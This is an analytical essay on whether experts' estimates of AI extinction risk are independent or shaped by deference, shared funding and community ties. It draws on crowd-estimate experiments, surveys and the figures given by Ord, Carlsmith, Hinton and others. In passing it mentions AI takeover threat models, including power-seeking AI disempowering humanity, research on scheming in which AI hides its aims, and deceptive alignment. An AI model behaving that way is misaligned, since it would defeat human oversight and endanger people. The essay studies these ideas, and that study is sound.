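Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the reasoning in a famous report on AI risk is sound, and 1% if it contains a serious flaw. Someone who thinks these equally likely should start at 5.5%. A researcher then checks the report and finds no errors. If she catches serious flaws half the time and never reports a false one, her finding raises the chance that the report is sound to two thirds and the chance of catastrophe to 7%. If a second reader is just as good at finding flaws, misses them independently of the first, and also finds none, the chance of catastrophe rises to 8.2%. More such readers couldn't raise it above 10%, because they can only show that the report is sound.

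The researcher adds evidence by Goldman's standard because she would have been less likely to endorse a flawed report. How much she adds depends on how hard the flaws are to find. If she would catch one only 10% of the time, her finding raises the estimated chance of catastrophe from 5.5% to just 5.7%. And if everyone in the field accepts a false premise without thinking about it, the second reader will overlook it just as the first did.

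In Coady's view, her agreement could add something even if she hadn't checked the report, as long as she trusted its authors and was good at judging which authors to trust. Her judgment is unlikely to add much when the report is famous, because most listeners already know its authors' reputation.

Lackey's conditions are easier to meet, and here they seem too lenient. The researcher may read the report attentively and compare it with everything she knows, yet still be bound to agree with it because she learned the subject from people who share its assumptions. Barnett's question about prediction handles that case better, but he recognises that it isn't enough on its own, because a follower who rolls a die to decide whether to agree is unpredictable but uninformative. Goldman's ratio handles both cases.

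How the listener found the researcher also matters. If readers who think they have found a serious flaw leave for other work, those who stay will say they found none, whether or not the report is sound. The listener would learn more from readers she had picked before they opened it. She also learns nothing about the report from a superforecaster's dismissal if he would have dismissed any forecast of dramatic change.

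### What happens when people see one another's estimates

Experiments on crowd estimates show how contact between members changes a group's answers. They use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure whether the group got closer to the truth.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students answered questions about Swiss geography and crime, estimating each answer five times and earning money for accuracy. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. Those who saw what others thought moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range of estimates, which made the range a worse guide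 for an outsider.

For example, suppose the right answer is 12 and three people guess 4, 8 and 18. Their average is 10, and 12 is well within their range. After seeing one another's guesses, they revise them to 9, 10 and 11. The average is still 10, but the range no longer includes 12. Each person was right to revise, because all three are now closer to the right answer, and their average error has fallen from 6 to 2. But an outsider who takes the narrower range as a sign of greater knowledge will rule out the right answer.

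Contact can also make a group's estimates more accurate. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as estimating the calories in a meal. They randomly assigned them to groups of 40, each of which was a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group in which nobody saw other people's answers. In the decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw their neighbours' average estimate before revising their own. In the centralised networks, one person was connected to everyone else, and the others saw only that person's estimate. Group estimates improved in the decentralised networks, but in the centralised networks the central person's influence could make them less accurate.

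The arithmetic of averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose everyone moves halfway towards the average of the estimates they see. In a decentralised network of this kind, the upward and downward moves cancel and the group's average stays the same. The average improves only if the people furthest off move more than the others. They did move more, because people with accurate estimates tended to revise them less. In a centralised network, 39 people move halfway towards the person in the middle, who moves halfway towards their average. That person's first guess then makes up half the group's average, up from one fortieth.

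In a later review, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 subjects and concluded that the effect of social influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on the shape of the network. For example, if a few huge guesses pull the average far above the truth, a randomly chosen person at the centre of the network will probably be closer to the truth than the average is, and the group may gain by following her.

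This complication matters here because estimates of AI extinction risk span several orders of magnitude. There is also no evidence that the most accurate people are the least willing to change their estimates. Someone who keeps her estimate of a meal's calories after seeing other guesses may know about food, but if she keeps her p(doom) after months of argument, nobody can yet check whether she knows more than her critics or is just stubborn. The experiments show that discussion can make a group's median better or worse, but not which happened to either group in the XPT.

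### How to read a group's median

Analysts can calculate a margin of error for a median of 88 forecasts from the spread of the forecasts, much as they would for a poll. That margin estimates how much the median might have changed if the organisers had recruited 88 other people from the same population. It leaves out any error that the whole population shares. If superforecasters as a group are too reluctant to expect dramatic change, recruiting 10,000 of them would make the median more precise without removing that bias. A larger survey of AI safety researchers would have the same problem if their shared reading had misled them.

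Since dependence is not evidence against a median, it changes only how much weight the reader should give the median relative to her own judgment. Suppose she is as accurate as one member of the group and her errors are unrelated to theirs. She should move 98% of the way towards the average of 50 independent people, but only 76% of the way if r is 0.3. Even if all 50 share a single opinion, she should still move halfway, since there is at least one judgment behind it. (These percentages apply to the logarithm of the odds, which suits small probabilities better than percentage points do.)

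A median of all 117 extinction forecasts in the XPT would give the superforecasters three times the weight of the AI experts, because more of them took part. But if r is 0.3 within each group, the groups share no errors with each other and their members are equally accurate, the two groups should have almost equal weight.

Even the private forecasts from the XPT's first round contain any errors that participants had already picked up from shared books and habits. The written reasons are more useful for finding such errors, because a reader can see how many separate lines of evidence the forecasters rely on. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, five forecasters with unrelated errors are worth more than 50 whose errors have a correlation of 0.3.

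## How closely connected are the people who give high estimates, and do they hear the other side?

Researchers can already count the meetings, co-authored papers and grants that connect forecasters, but nobody can yet measure how much the forecasters' errors about 2100 overlap. These connections show who could have influenced whom, but not whether any influence occurred.

### Who had been to an EA meetup

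In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 42% covers all the experts, including generalists and specialists in biological, nuclear and climate risk, and attending one meetup is weak evidence of belonging to a community. The percentages also don't show whether attendees gave higher estimates for AI than the others did.

Even if they did, attendance might explain only part of the gap. Suppose 42% of the 29 AI experts who gave a forecast for extinction, or 12 people, had been to a meetup, and they gave the 12 highest figures. The median of the remaining 17 would be the ninth-lowest of the original 29 figures. It would match the superforecasters' 0.38% only if at least nine of the 29 had given 0.38% or less. The AI experts may have attended more often than the others, so leaving out the attenders could lower the median further.

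In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger called the question of who the experts were "a very good criticism" of the tournament, since some had closer ties to EA and may have been younger than people usually expect experts to be. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, 11 people concerned about AI risk argued with 11 sceptics. The organisers deliberately used the EA network to find the concerned participants, asking people in EA and staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, for recommendations.

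### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship in AI safety and in AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased systems. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked people who had written a paper together, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1% of links were between two people in the same field, compared with the roughly half expected if authors had paired up at random.

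The headline figure of 83.1% makes the division look cleaner than it is. Roytburg and Miller counted 51% of these authors as mixed, meaning that their papers matched both safety and ethics keywords. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stayed inside their own camp. These two percentages produce the overall 83.1% if the calculation includes only two kinds of author. So Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out the mixed authors, about half the network, or to have assigned each of them to a side.

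They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, and concluded that a few individuals hold the two together. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 53%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between the camps. Another of their measures shows more directly that the camps are separate, but only modestly. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels.

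The study provides little evidence about p(doom). It counts work on robustness and similar technical problems as safety, and people who do that work may have no view about extinction. It also leaves out web forums, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. Ethics researchers also aren't exactly the other side in a dispute about probabilities. Their main complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that attention to unlikely catastrophes draws money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. A safety researcher could agree that the money is badly spent and keep the same estimate. A study of whether safety researchers hear the case for a low estimate would have to count their ties with people who make that case.

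### What AI researchers know about the case for concern

Field (2025) surveyed AI researchers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailing 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated how well they knew several technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to believe that others overstate catastrophic risks and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation tended to say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but the evidence is a set of correlations between answers, and any statistically significant correlation of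 at least 0.25 counted as a link. Answers can be correlated in this way without people falling into two separate groups.

Many respondents hardly knew the ideas behind the case for high risk:

| Term | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
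| Scalable oversight | How to supervise systems that become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

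People who knew terms such as "scalable oversight" and "instrumental convergence" were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that others overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

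Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the survey would show the same pattern if people became worried first and learned the vocabulary afterwards, or if they picked up both from the same friends. A critic who suspects community reinforcement could therefore cite it too.

The survey is even weaker evidence about safety researchers. Their average answers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them responded. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the survey. The overall response rate was 10%, and people with strong views about AI risk may have been more likely to reply.

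Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. None clearly changed opinions, though only 87 people got past this stage. This is slight evidence against the idea that people come to accept the case for high risk just by encountering it, but spending years among colleagues who accept it could still have an effect.

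Field's survey is better evidence that many AI researchers haven't heard the concerned side than that concerned experts haven't heard the sceptics. People in a small group should also be more likely to know someone in a large group than the reverse, because every acquaintance between the groups includes one person from each. If 1,000 concerned researchers and 100,000 others had 5,000 such acquaintances between them, a concerned researcher would know five of the others on average, but at most one in 20 of the others would know a concerned researcher. The minority can therefore hardly avoid hearing the majority's opinion, though it may not take that opinion seriously.

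Some safety researchers have made little effort to be heard outside their circle. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

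### How money, forums and training could reinforce belief

A small circle of donors with ties to EA pays for much of the work on AI safety outside companies. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism of the network comes from a publication the network funds. Another large donor, the Future Fund, got its money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed after FTX went bankrupt in 2022.

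A funder can affect what people believe without asking for any particular conclusion. Suppose a researcher has a grant to study how AI might escape human control. If she concludes that the chance is one in 10,000, she gives her funder a reason not to renew the grant. Even if she is honest, she may check the arguments for that conclusion more carefully than the arguments against it. People at AI companies face pressure in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

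Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that the AI safety community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They studied four practices: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They imagine an undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. Swayed by what she reads there, she chooses a career in AI risk and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. At every stage she hears from people who already think AI risk is urgent and whose approval probably matters to her. The example shows how belief could grow without new evidence, but the student is hypothetical and may also meet good arguments along the way.

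Supporters of the AI safety field describe its recruitment openly. *Building the field of AI safety* attributes much of the field's growth to active recruitment and training. It gives the example of BlueDot Impact, whose small staff has taught thousands of people about AI safety and helped them look for work in it. The simplest reason for such efforts, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, is that a person who brings an equally talented friend into the field for life nearly doubles her own lifetime impact.

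A field that recruits through friends can grow large from very few people. If ten people each bring in one friend a year, and every recruit does the same, the field will have 10,240 members after ten years, all of whom could trace their interest back to the first ten. Each recruit may still have weighed the argument for herself rather than copied the views of the friend who brought her in.

Newcomers also have to impress people already in the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that matches early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer describes admission to the programme as nearly as competitive as Harvard's. To join the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, newcomers must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators don't regard a job in the field as enough. Selecting people this way may well keep standards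 high, but it also favours applicants who sound like the people choosing them.

Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends and partners who work in the same office or at an AI company. Someone who doubts the case for high risk may therefore have friendships or a relationship to lose. Transformer warns that in such a setting people may mistake groupthink for truth.

The same closeness could affect how researchers read new evidence. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research into scheming, in which AI systems hide their real aims, with studies of ape language 50 years ago, when researchers read too much into what the animals did. The paper says that a small, overlapping set of authors from one community wrote most of the papers claiming that AI had gone rogue, and that people worried about AI may be prone to over-interpret its behaviour. Its authors take the risk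 seriously and want more careful tests.

### Which arguments get found

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who is sceptical of very high estimates, argues that people put more effort into finding and spreading arguments for high risk than arguments against it. If so, even a careful reader could end up with an estimate that is too high.

Suppose there are ten good arguments that the risk is high and ten that it is low, and each should multiply or divide the odds by 1.5. Someone who knew all 20 would end up where she started. But suppose the people looking for arguments have found eight of those for high risk and only two of those against it. A newcomer who starts at 1% and gives each of the arguments found its proper weight will end up at about 10%.

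Her error comes from her reading list, not from deferring to anyone or misjudging any single argument. She could correct it if she knew how thoroughly people had searched for arguments on each side. If they would have found eight arguments for and two against regardless of the truth, the count shouldn't change her view at all.

More work has gone into arguing for high risk than against it, but that doesn't prove that good arguments against it are missing. People who find the case convincing have a reason to spend years on it, while people who find it weak may write one essay and move on. Some objections also take little work to find, such as that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, or that people have predicted powerful AI too early before.

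Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher on existential risk, criticised deference and homogeneity in EA in her 2020 essay *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists*. She argued that a movement that seeks out people with the same values risks becoming intellectually uniform and relying too heavily on a few admired leaders. That would make Sempere's problem worse, because members would look for arguments in the same places and might not pursue an objection that a respected person had already dismissed. The essay was about EA's culture in general and did not measure anyone's beliefs about AI. Cremer published it on EA's own forum, so members could at least read it.

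Some funders have tried to correct the imbalance by paying for objections. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its probability estimates about advanced AI, in either direction. FTX, the fund's backer, collapsed two months later. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023. One winning essay argued that deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its makers' aims, was less than 1% likely by default. Another argued that financial markets weren't behaving as if AI were about to transform the economy.

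These contests count strongly against the idea that the community refuses to listen. But a funder chooses the judges and can reward a good objection without changing its mind. A single prize pays for much less work than a salary, though most salaried people in AI safety spend their time trying to make AI safer rather than arguing that it is dangerous. Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the practices that sustain the community, and the competitions could do so even while attracting real criticism.

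### Why close ties don't show copying

People in the community also disagree with one another in public. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings drew many researchers into the field, argued at length on a blog about how suddenly AI might overtake humans. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, reports that they opposed the field's standard views more than the interviewer expected and seemed more divided on many important questions than an outsider might think. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain AI models by their inner workings, "misguided". He blames the enthusiasm on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers.

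Such disputes make it unlikely that everyone is just repeating a few leaders, but they don't rule out a shared mistake. People can argue about the details of a claim that none of them has checked. For example, two researchers may disagree over whether humans will lose control of AI in five years or in 50, even though both got the belief that it will happen from the same essay.

Some concerned experts came from outside this network. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both warned that AI could endanger civilisation, built their careers in mainstream machine learning long before safety fellowships existed. They may since have read the same arguments as everyone else, but the community didn't recruit them into AI.

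Specialists in every field tend to know one another. Academics so often have partners in the same profession that the difficulty of finding two jobs at one university has a name, the two-body problem. Cardiologists share journals, conferences and funders, and their agreement is still treated as evidence. But they can learn from a trial that a treatment doesn't work. Neither concerned experts nor superforecasters can test a forecast for 2100 this way, so a mistake that spread through either group could last much longer.

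Close ties can also result from shared belief. Suppose 100 people in different cities study the case for AI risk, independently estimate a 20% chance of extinction, and then move to Berkeley to work together. Another 100 move to Berkeley first and adopt their housemates' estimate of 20%. A map of friendships, grants and joint papers could look the same for both groups.

Researchers could tell the two apart if they had each person's estimate from before and after the move. A competitive programme such as MATS would allow a better test, because applicants who barely got in are probably much like those who barely missed. If estimates rose over the following year among those who got in but not among the others, the programme would be the likely cause. Researchers would then need to find out why, since a participant might raise her estimate because she had learned a better argument or because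 everyone around her already had a high one.

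## Where do concerned experts get their numbers?

Nobody seems to have recorded researchers' estimates before and after they joined the AI safety community. But some people have said whose views they rely on, and several of the people behind the most repeated figures have explained how they reached them. These accounts show a good deal of deference. Even so, the best-known figures are not copies of one another, and when Scott Alexander and Geoffrey Hinton adjusted their p(doom) for other people's opinions, both lowered it.

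### Whom people say they follow

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a short survey about AI timelines (forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive). It asked who they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, and they could name themselves. Clarke and McCaffary (2023) counted the answers in *Deference on AI timelines*.

The two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had written a report in 2020 that used the computing power needed to train AI to forecast when it would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with at least about twice as many mentions as anyone ranked below the four. So respondents named Cotra at least roughly four times as often as anyone outside this group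 of five. The results hardly changed when Clarke and McCaffary gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

Three of the five people overlap as sources. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Yudkowsky in a second cluster with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, and Kokotajlo in a third by himself. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular names defer to people in these clusters. The survey recorded only the person a respondent named, so it would not show, for example, that a named friend had taken his date from Cotra.

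Many people named themselves, which is evidence against wholesale copying, though perhaps not very strong evidence. Clarke thought that people with their own views had more reason to respond, since it is "cool" to have them. One respondent later wrote that they had probably been too eager to claim an independent view, when much of what they had was confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from those around them. Even where they thought they had their own opinion, they said, it owed a lot to Cotra saying 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo saying five to seven years.

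The survey has other weaknesses. Anyone could answer it, and it recorded the order of people's sources but not how much weight they gave each one. Respondents also had to decide how much checking made a borrowed view their own. Clarke and McCaffary wrote that the respondents probably didn't represent forum users, let alone everyone who discusses AI timelines. A commenter noted that Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave less weight to Cotra and more to the forecasting groups Samotsvety and Metaculus.

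The main problem with applying the survey to p(doom) is that it covered forum users' views on dates, not experts' views on extinction. Someone can take a date from Cotra and still judge the danger for herself. The people at the top of the list also disagree about the danger. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 20%, whereas Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain. Someone who deferred to this group could end up almost anywhere between those views, depending on whom she listened to.

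### Saying whose view it is

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quote an AI timeline have worked one out themselves, and that everyone treats everyone else's timeline as independent when all of them come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He worried that this would make the community too sure of its timelines and too slow to change them, and that friends could drift towards the same timeline for no good reason. He also worried that people who never say how they defer never have to check whether they are doing it sensibly.

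Clarke asked people to say whom they were deferring to, and to ask others how they had reached their views. He didn't ask them to stop deferring. For example, someone might say that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but hasn't read enough to know whether she accepts its assumptions. That is much more useful to a listener than "median 2030". Clarke thought conversations about p(doom) would benefit in the same way.

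A commenter on the post had spent the previous year asking people whom they deferred to, and mostly got no answer. He recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon pass some threshold (he had forgotten which), because smart people they trusted were saying so. He asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others like them and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI passed the threshold about a year later. The dozen opinions may have been worth little more than Hassabis's alone, but he was in a position to know.

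Another commenter objected that people often defer without noticing. Someone who hears that AI is ten years away for certain technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded her, when she actually trusts the speaker and is using the reasons as an excuse. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments, or never have heard them. Replying to a similar point, Clarke said that accepting an argument because it is convincing isn't deference, so an independent impression can include other people's arguments. His definition is clear enough, but it doesn't help a person tell whether she was convinced or deferred. She could ask herself whether the argument would have convinced her if a stranger had made it.

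A third commenter described the reverse habit, which he called anti-deference. If Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, says that current methods can't lead to general intelligence, people who distrust him may become more confident that these methods will. Marcus would still be influencing their estimates, but in the opposite direction. Superforecasters who distrust AI enthusiasts could make the same mistake.

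### How much weight Yudkowsky should get

The longest argument about deference in this community concerns Yudkowsky. In 2022 he published an essay that treated extinction by AI as virtually certain. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) replied that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his probability no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

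Ben Garfinkel's evidence was a series of confident predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power finding key insights and building an AI that rewrote its own code. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. AI progress has since depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had emphasised more than Yudkowsky did. Garfinkel added that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the arguments for it still had important gaps.

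Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, who was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction. Garfinkel also thought there was roughly a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. So the examples can show that Yudkowsky has sometimes been badly overconfident, but they can't show how often this has happened.

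Garfinkel worried that new members would defer to Yudkowsky, or to others who had already done so. A very high estimate can raise someone's average a lot even if she gives it little weight. Suppose a newcomer's own reading suggests 5%, and she gives one fifth of the weight to somebody who says 99%. Her average is about 24%, and nearly 20 of those points come from the other person. If she then tells a friend "about a quarter" without saying how she got there, he may take it for a moderate estimate that she reached alone.

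Some critics replied that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. If Yudkowsky's probabilities on his biggest claims were twice what they should be, so that claims he considers 90% likely were really 45% likely, he would do terribly in a forecasting contest. But a grant-maker looking for neglected problems might still learn more from him than from a cautious person who rarely says anything new. On this view, people should correct for his overconfidence and then give the corrected view a good deal of weight. Others answered that an original thinker need not be good at putting probabilities on his ideas. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

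The critics are right about where to look for ideas, but a p(doom) is a probability, and Garfinkel's examples matter when estimating one. The examples are less useful for explaining why concerned experts are concerned. Most of these experts give figures far below Yudkowsky's, so they can't simply have copied his number. They could still have taken his argument and attached a lower number to it, in which case they share a source even though their estimates differ.

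### Where the best-known figures came from

80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that grew out of EA, published one of the earliest widely read estimates. In 2017 it put the chance of a "severe, even existential" catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1% to 10%, and presented the range as its own estimate. The range includes severe catastrophes that people survive and recover from, so it is not a probability of extinction.

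In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, complained that the 80,000 Hours range, which stopped at 10%, was too low to represent the specialists. Based on private correspondence in 2017, he believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations put the risk of existential catastrophe from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Another reader doubted this and offered to bet against it. Bensinger also thought that EA writers tended to publish low numbers to avoid sounding alarmist. If he was right, social pressure lowered the published figures that newcomers saw, even if it raised the ones they heard in private.

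In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated a one-in-ten chance that AI not aligned with human values would cause an existential catastrophe within the next century. This matches the top of the 80,000 Hours range, but he reached it differently. He started with about an even chance, based on his reading of expert opinion, that AI systems able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive in that time. His one in ten therefore implies a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if they do arrive, which was his own judgment. An expert in the XPT named Ord's book as the source of the forecasts. People discussing AI sometimes also quote Ord's figure of one in six, which covers existential risk from all causes.

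In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed estimate of the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He calculated it by multiplying the probabilities of six steps.

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and has advanced skills | 65% | 65% |
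| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe versions is much harder than building unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith worked out his figure himself, but he had seen other people's. For the first step he drew partly on Open Philanthropy's own research, including Cotra's report. When Bensinger questioned his estimate, he named the public estimates he remembered best, which were Ord's 10% and the 5% medians of two surveys. The match with his own 5% may be a coincidence, but someone who can adjust six numbers can easily end up near a result that already feels reasonable. Carlsmith was unsure of the figure and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. He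 also said that safety researchers were not like the UN's panel of climate scientists, partly because of strong selection effects, so he wasn't simply passing on their opinion.

In May 2022 he added a sentence to the report saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't specify there which steps had changed, and none of them had to change much. Raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value (from 65% to 75%, for example, or from 40% to 46%) doubles the total. New evidence could easily do that, and so could a colleague whose opinion moved him a little on every step.

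Anyone who puts their own probabilities into Carlsmith's table makes a new estimate but keeps his six steps. Bensinger suspected that long chains of steps like this one make estimates too low, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps didn't. Carlsmith replied that such routes probably made up no more than about half of the risk. If Bensinger was right, everyone who uses the table will tend to underestimate the risk, even if they choose their probabilities independently.

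Others have made estimates without this table. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. He based this on several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI itself, or people using it, would then act against humanity on a large scale. Katja Grace of AI Impacts worked through her own estimate in *Will AI end everything?* (2023), a talk at an EA conference. The most common feedback was that the talk made listeners feel they could think about the question themselves instead of deferring.

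So later figures did more than repeat Ord's one in ten. They share some inputs, especially the view that human-level AI is likely to arrive this century, and the forecasters could read one another's work. The figures reflect more independent judgment than the charge of copying suggests, but less than the number of published figures would imply.

Repetition can also change what a figure means. In 2023 Christiano put about 50% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Headlines reported this as a 50% chance of "doom", although his figure for extinction was less than half that. Karnofsky once wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of AI takeover, in one scenario, below 10% or above 90%. A list of public p(doom) figures now gives his as 10–90%.

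### "More than 10%" within ten years

A forecast that spread quickly in September 2026 was even harder to trace. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, said AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within ten years, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (凤凰网, 2026). NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called Coxon "correct". The day after the resignation, a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about the forecast, and he said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate".

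Three experts appeared to hold the same view within two days, although Coxon and Hubinger had been colleagues and Hinton was responding to a number the interviewer had given him. A list of p(doom) figures credits the forecast to Hubinger, but it is unclear whether he gave the number himself or only agreed with Coxon. In NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton calls it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. He adds that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, so he might have accepted 5% or 20% as readily as 10%.

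The news reports included no calculation behind the forecast. Coxon explained his concern partly by citing what he had heard from other people. 凤凰网 quotes him saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully with the press but express fear in private. Coxon was well placed to hear this, and his report is evidence of what insiders believe. But for someone who already counts those insiders' opinions, his report of them isn't a separate reason for worry.

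### People who lower their own figures

Hinton's usual figure is 10–20%. In a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he said that he actually puts the existential threat above 50% but doesn't say so because other people think it is lower (recording published June 2024, at about 38 minutes). He considers 10–20% plausible after taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

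This is a large adjustment. If Hinton's own figure were 55% and the people he listens to averaged 5%, he could reach 15% only by giving them 80% of the weight. Someone who hears "10–20%" from a Nobel prizewinner may take it as his own reading of the evidence, when it could mostly reflect his acquaintances' opinions. The range also doesn't show how much he disagrees with them, because he himself thinks doom is more likely than not.

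Hinton has also applied his figure to different events. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reports it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. TechSpot quotes him giving the same 10–20% as the chance that AI systems "take over", which people might survive, and calling it "just a wild guess". By September 2026 he was accepting 10% for extinction within a decade. He had also come to expect AI much sooner, which could justify keeping the number while shortening the period. Or he may use the number mainly to say that the risk is serious. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, complained that the number had no basis in science or research. Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

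Huang is right that there is no calculation behind the range. It still has some value, because informed people's opinions are evidence. But anyone who uses it as evidence needs to know whose opinions went into it, and Hinton hasn't said.

Alexander, by contrast, explained his adjustment in detail. He lowered his estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25% after the XPT because he wants people who reject vaccines to trust experts over their own instincts, and it seemed hypocritical to ignore experts himself. McCluskey's account of the tournament made him less willing to defer, because the sceptics' arguments it described were ones he had already heard and rejected. He moved a little over a third of the way to 5%, the top of the range he took from the tournament, and said he couldn't make himself go any lower.

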